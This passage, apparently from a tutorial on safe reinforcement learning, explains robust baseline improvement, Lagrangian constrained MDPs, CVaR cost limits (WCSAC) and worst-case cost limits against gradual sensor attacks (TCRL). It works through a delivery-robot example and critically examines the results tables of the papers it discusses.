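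Optimising this objective is NP-hard even for (s,a)-rectangular sets. The adversary must find one model that is bad for the new policy and good for the baseline, and a change that lowers one return may lower the other too. Petrik and colleagues also show that the agent may need to randomise. If one action improves on the baseline by 1 only under model A, and another does so only under model B, neither action alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an average improvement of ½.

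Their approximate algorithm assumes that the model has no errors for the baseline's own actions. The baseline's return is then a fixed number, so the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP. Companies often have plenty of data about the policy they already use, but the data are not perfect, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds. In tests on customer interactions and energy trading, the algorithm did best in most cases when data were scarce. It kept to the baseline where the model was unreliable and changed actions elsewhere, whereas planning with the nominal model sometimes did much worse than the baseline.

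### A separate limit on cost

All these objectives combine safety and performance in one return. A constrained MDP keeps them apart by adding a cost c to each step, such as 1 for entering a dangerous area and 0 otherwise. The agent solves

max over π of E[ Σ γᵗrₜ ], subject to E[ Σ γᵗcₜ ] ≤ d

where d is the designer's limit on the expected total cost.

Suppose the robot's operator allows a negative return on at most 0.5% of days. The shortcut exceeds this limit, with a negative return on 1% of days, while the other two policies never have one. Of those two, the main road has the higher mean return, so it is the best single policy. Unlike the worst-case criterion, the limit does not favour staying in the depot once the main road is safe enough.

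The usual way to solve such problems is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight κ:

max over π, min over κ ≥ 0, of { return(π) − κ [ cost(π) − d ] }

Training repeats these steps:

1. Start with some value of κ, such as 0.
2. Update the policy to increase its return minus κ times its cost.
3. Estimate the policy's expected cost. If it is above d, raise κ. If it is below d, lower κ, but not below 0.
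4. Return to step 2 until the policy and κ settle.

In the robot example, κ starts at 0, so the shortcut is best. The shortcut's cost is above the limit, so κ rises. When κ reaches 195, the penalty of 0.01 × 195 cancels the shortcut's advantage of 1.95, and the robot switches to the main road. The cost is now below the limit, so κ falls and the robot goes back to the shortcut.

The updates can therefore alternate between the two roads. If the robot tosses a coin each morning to choose between them, it has a negative return on exactly 0.5% of days and a mean return of 7.725, which is higher than the main road's 6.75. So if the operator allows random choices, the limit still lets the robot cross the bridge on half of days.

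### When the average hides the danger

A limit on expected cost can also permit rare disasters. A policy with zero cost in 99% of runs and a cost of 1,000 in the rest has an average cost of 10, which satisfies a limit of 15. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the agent usually exceeds the limit. The agent can move at each of two steps, for a reward and a cost of 1 each time, and the limit is 1.95. If it moves with probability 0.9 at each step, its expected cost is 1.8, which satisfies the limit, but in 81% of runs it moves twice and its cost is 2.

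Their method, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, limits the CVaR of the cost, which here means the average over the costliest fraction α of runs. One neural network estimates the mean total cost and another its variance. If the cost follows a normal distribution,

CVaR_α(cost) = mean + k_α × standard deviation

where k_α depends only on α and is about 1.75 for α = 0.1. The Lagrangian method then raises κ whenever this estimate exceeds d.

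Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard. Each step inside the hazard cost 1, and the limit was 15. The table gives averages over 300 test runs, 100 for each of three training runs:

| Limit applied to | Mean cost | Mean cost in the worst tenth of runs | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Mean cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
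| CVaR, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

Limiting the mean cost reduced it from 21.7 to 14.3 but more than doubled the cost of the worst tenth of runs, which accounted for nearly all the remaining cost. The mildest CVaR limit did better on every measure, including return. With only three training runs, however, one bad policy could account for much of this difference.

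Tightening the limit from α = 0.5 to α = 0.1 lowered the return by 0.62 and reduced the mean cost in the worst tenth of runs from 17.9 to 14.3. Whether that is overly conservative depends on how strictly the designer needs to keep that cost below 15. At α = 0.5, the mean cost over the worst half of runs was 3.6, so the agent left most of its allowance unused.

The normal approximation may be partly responsible, because it can be badly wrong when most runs have zero cost. For the policy with a cost of 1,000 in 1% of runs, it gives a CVaR of about 185 at α = 0.1, when the true value is 100, and about 275 at α = 0.01, when the true value is 1,000. The method can therefore be too cautious about moderately bad runs and not cautious enough about the worst ones.

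### Limits on the worst-case cost

A policy may satisfy its limit in training but break it when its sensor readings are wrong. Robust constrained methods therefore apply the limit to the highest expected cost an adversary could cause, while still maximising ordinary return. If no policy can meet the limit, κ keeps rising until the penalty outweighs the reward. Suppose lightning could strike the delivery robot on up to 1% of days if it goes out on the road and up to 0.9% if it stays in the depot, and the operator again allows a negative return on at most 0.5% of days under every model. As κ rises, the robot eventually stays in the depot, even though it still breaks the limit there.

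*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a worst-case limit to protect against false readings that build up gradually, as a drifting sensor might produce. It estimates the worst-case cost of each action much as WocaR-RL estimates its worst-case return, but takes a maximum over future costs instead of a minimum over future returns. The training formula in the paper also has a minimum here, which looks like a mistake, since it would estimate the mildest attack. TCRL also limits the correlation between rewards at different times and how quickly their distribution changes, both meant to make the agent's rewards harder for an attacker to predict.

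Xu and colleagues compared TCRL with the same constrained algorithm without robust training, on four tasks with simulated robots:

| Task | Return without attack, standard | Return without attack, TCRL | Cost under gradual attack, standard | Cost under gradual attack, TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 808 | 669 | 75.4 | 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 1132 | 1032 | 241.5 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 175 | 161 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
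| Car-Run | 814 | 760 | 30.8 | 0.2 |

Without an attack, TCRL reduced return by 7% to 17% and, on the two ball tasks, reduced cost from 7.8 and 4.6 to zero. On Car-Circle, it reduced return without an attack by 8% but increased return under attack by 17%. Its reduction in cost under attack on that task was well within the variation between runs.

The gradual attack cannot have been the worst case, although the researchers call it that. The attacker aimed for a low return and a high cost, with more weight on the return. TCRL's return was higher under attack than without it on all four tasks, rising from 760 to 900 on Car-Run, and its cost barely changed, so the attacker would have come closer to its aim by leaving the readings alone. A different attack, designed only to raise the cost and not required to build up gradually, raised TCRL's cost to between three and four times the figures in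 the table.

The worst-case limit reduced the cost under the gradual attack. When Xu and colleagues removed it and kept the two reward constraints, the cost rose from 3.8 to 17.5 on Ball-Circle and from 0.2 to 20.5 on Car-Run, while the return under attack fell by 1% and 4%. They ran this comparison only under attack, so it does not show how much of TCRL's loss in ordinary return came from the worst-case limit and how much from the reward constraints.
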